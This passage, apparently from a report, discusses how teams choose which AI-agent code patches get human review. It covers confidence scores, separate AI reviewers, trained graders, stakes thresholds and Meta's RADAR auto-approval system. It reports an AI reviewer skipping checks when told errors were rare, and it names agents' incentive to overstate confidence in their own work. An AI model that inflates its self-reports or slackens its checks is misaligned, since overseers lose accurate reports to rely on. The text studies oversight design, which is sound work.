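Better presentation doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

AI reviewers can also check less when they are told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed draft briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews and let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped.

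A team can avoid much of this by using the agent's confidence score to choose what to review, then hiding the score from the reviewer. The reviewer can still see evidence, such as test output. But if the team reviews only low-confidence work, reviewers will know that each patch is doubtful. Mixing in random audits makes that less obvious.

### Other ways to choose what to review

A separate model can review the patch so that the agent doesn't have to judge its own work. This removes the agent's incentive to exaggerate, but the reviewer has to be good enough at judging patches. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), weaker models reviewed patches from stronger coding agents, and in two sets of results they rejected about two thirds of the correct patches. Larger reviewers weren't consistently better. A weak reviewer could separate real defects from false alarms when it also received the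 official test results, so it seems to have lacked evidence more than ability.

Training also helps. SWE-RM, the grader that Shum and colleagues trained on test results, had an AUROC of 0.75–0.78, compared with 0.51–0.64 for the untrained models that Kaddour and colleagues asked to assess patches. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. Even a weak assessor can be worth running. The bug-finding prompt cost $0.52 per patch, so at $40 per human review it would pay for itself by saving two reviews per 100 patches.

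More tests are another option. Without any self-report, the generated tests in CP-Agent split the 117 programs into a group that was 81% correct and one that was 32% correct, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.75. But they rejected 29% of the correct programs, and at a threshold of 0.9, people would still need to review the better group. Contest problems also have exact answers that a slow program can work out, but a new search page has no such answer.

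A team can review by stakes without judging the patch itself. If review costs $40, a failure that costs $50, such as a mistake in a help page, gives a threshold of 0.2, while a $40,000 failure in payment code gives a threshold of 0.999. Confirming that level of reliability would take about 3,000 audited patches with no failures, so in practice the team should review all such payment changes, whatever confidence the agent states. A team can often estimate the stakes from the files a patch changes, and the agent can't alter them by sounding sure, but they don't show whether the patch works.

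*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for dropping human review altogether because it provides no real assurance and can't keep up with AI coding. The first claim seems too strong, since even reviewers who catch only half of the failures are worth using on patches that are doubtful enough. The second has better support, including from Meta.

### Evidence from Meta

At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for most of the growth, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's response, a system called RADAR that approves some changes without human review. An AI-written change normally has to pass several checks:

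- It comes from an approved source. For one group of agents, each kind of task needs 60 days without a production incident and few reverted changes.
- It stays out of restricted areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting rules.
- A model trained to predict production incidents ranks it among the safer changes. The cutoff is the safest 50% for trusted sources and 20% for most others.
- A separate AI reviewer finds only safe kinds of change, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

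RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and over 331,000 of them have gone into Meta's code. Its changes were reverted a third as often as others and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects the safest changes, so these rates would be lower even if its review added nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. A fairer test would send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

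RADAR shows that a company can choose, at a very large scale, what people review, but it doesn't use the writing agent's own confidence. No deployment reported in 2026 appears to rely mainly on that confidence. A team could start by using it only to add reviews. If a change passed every other check but the agent stated a confidence of 0.4, a person would review it. A confidence of 0.99 would never exempt a change that another check had flagged. If the agent always reported high confidence, the team would still do the same reviews as before.
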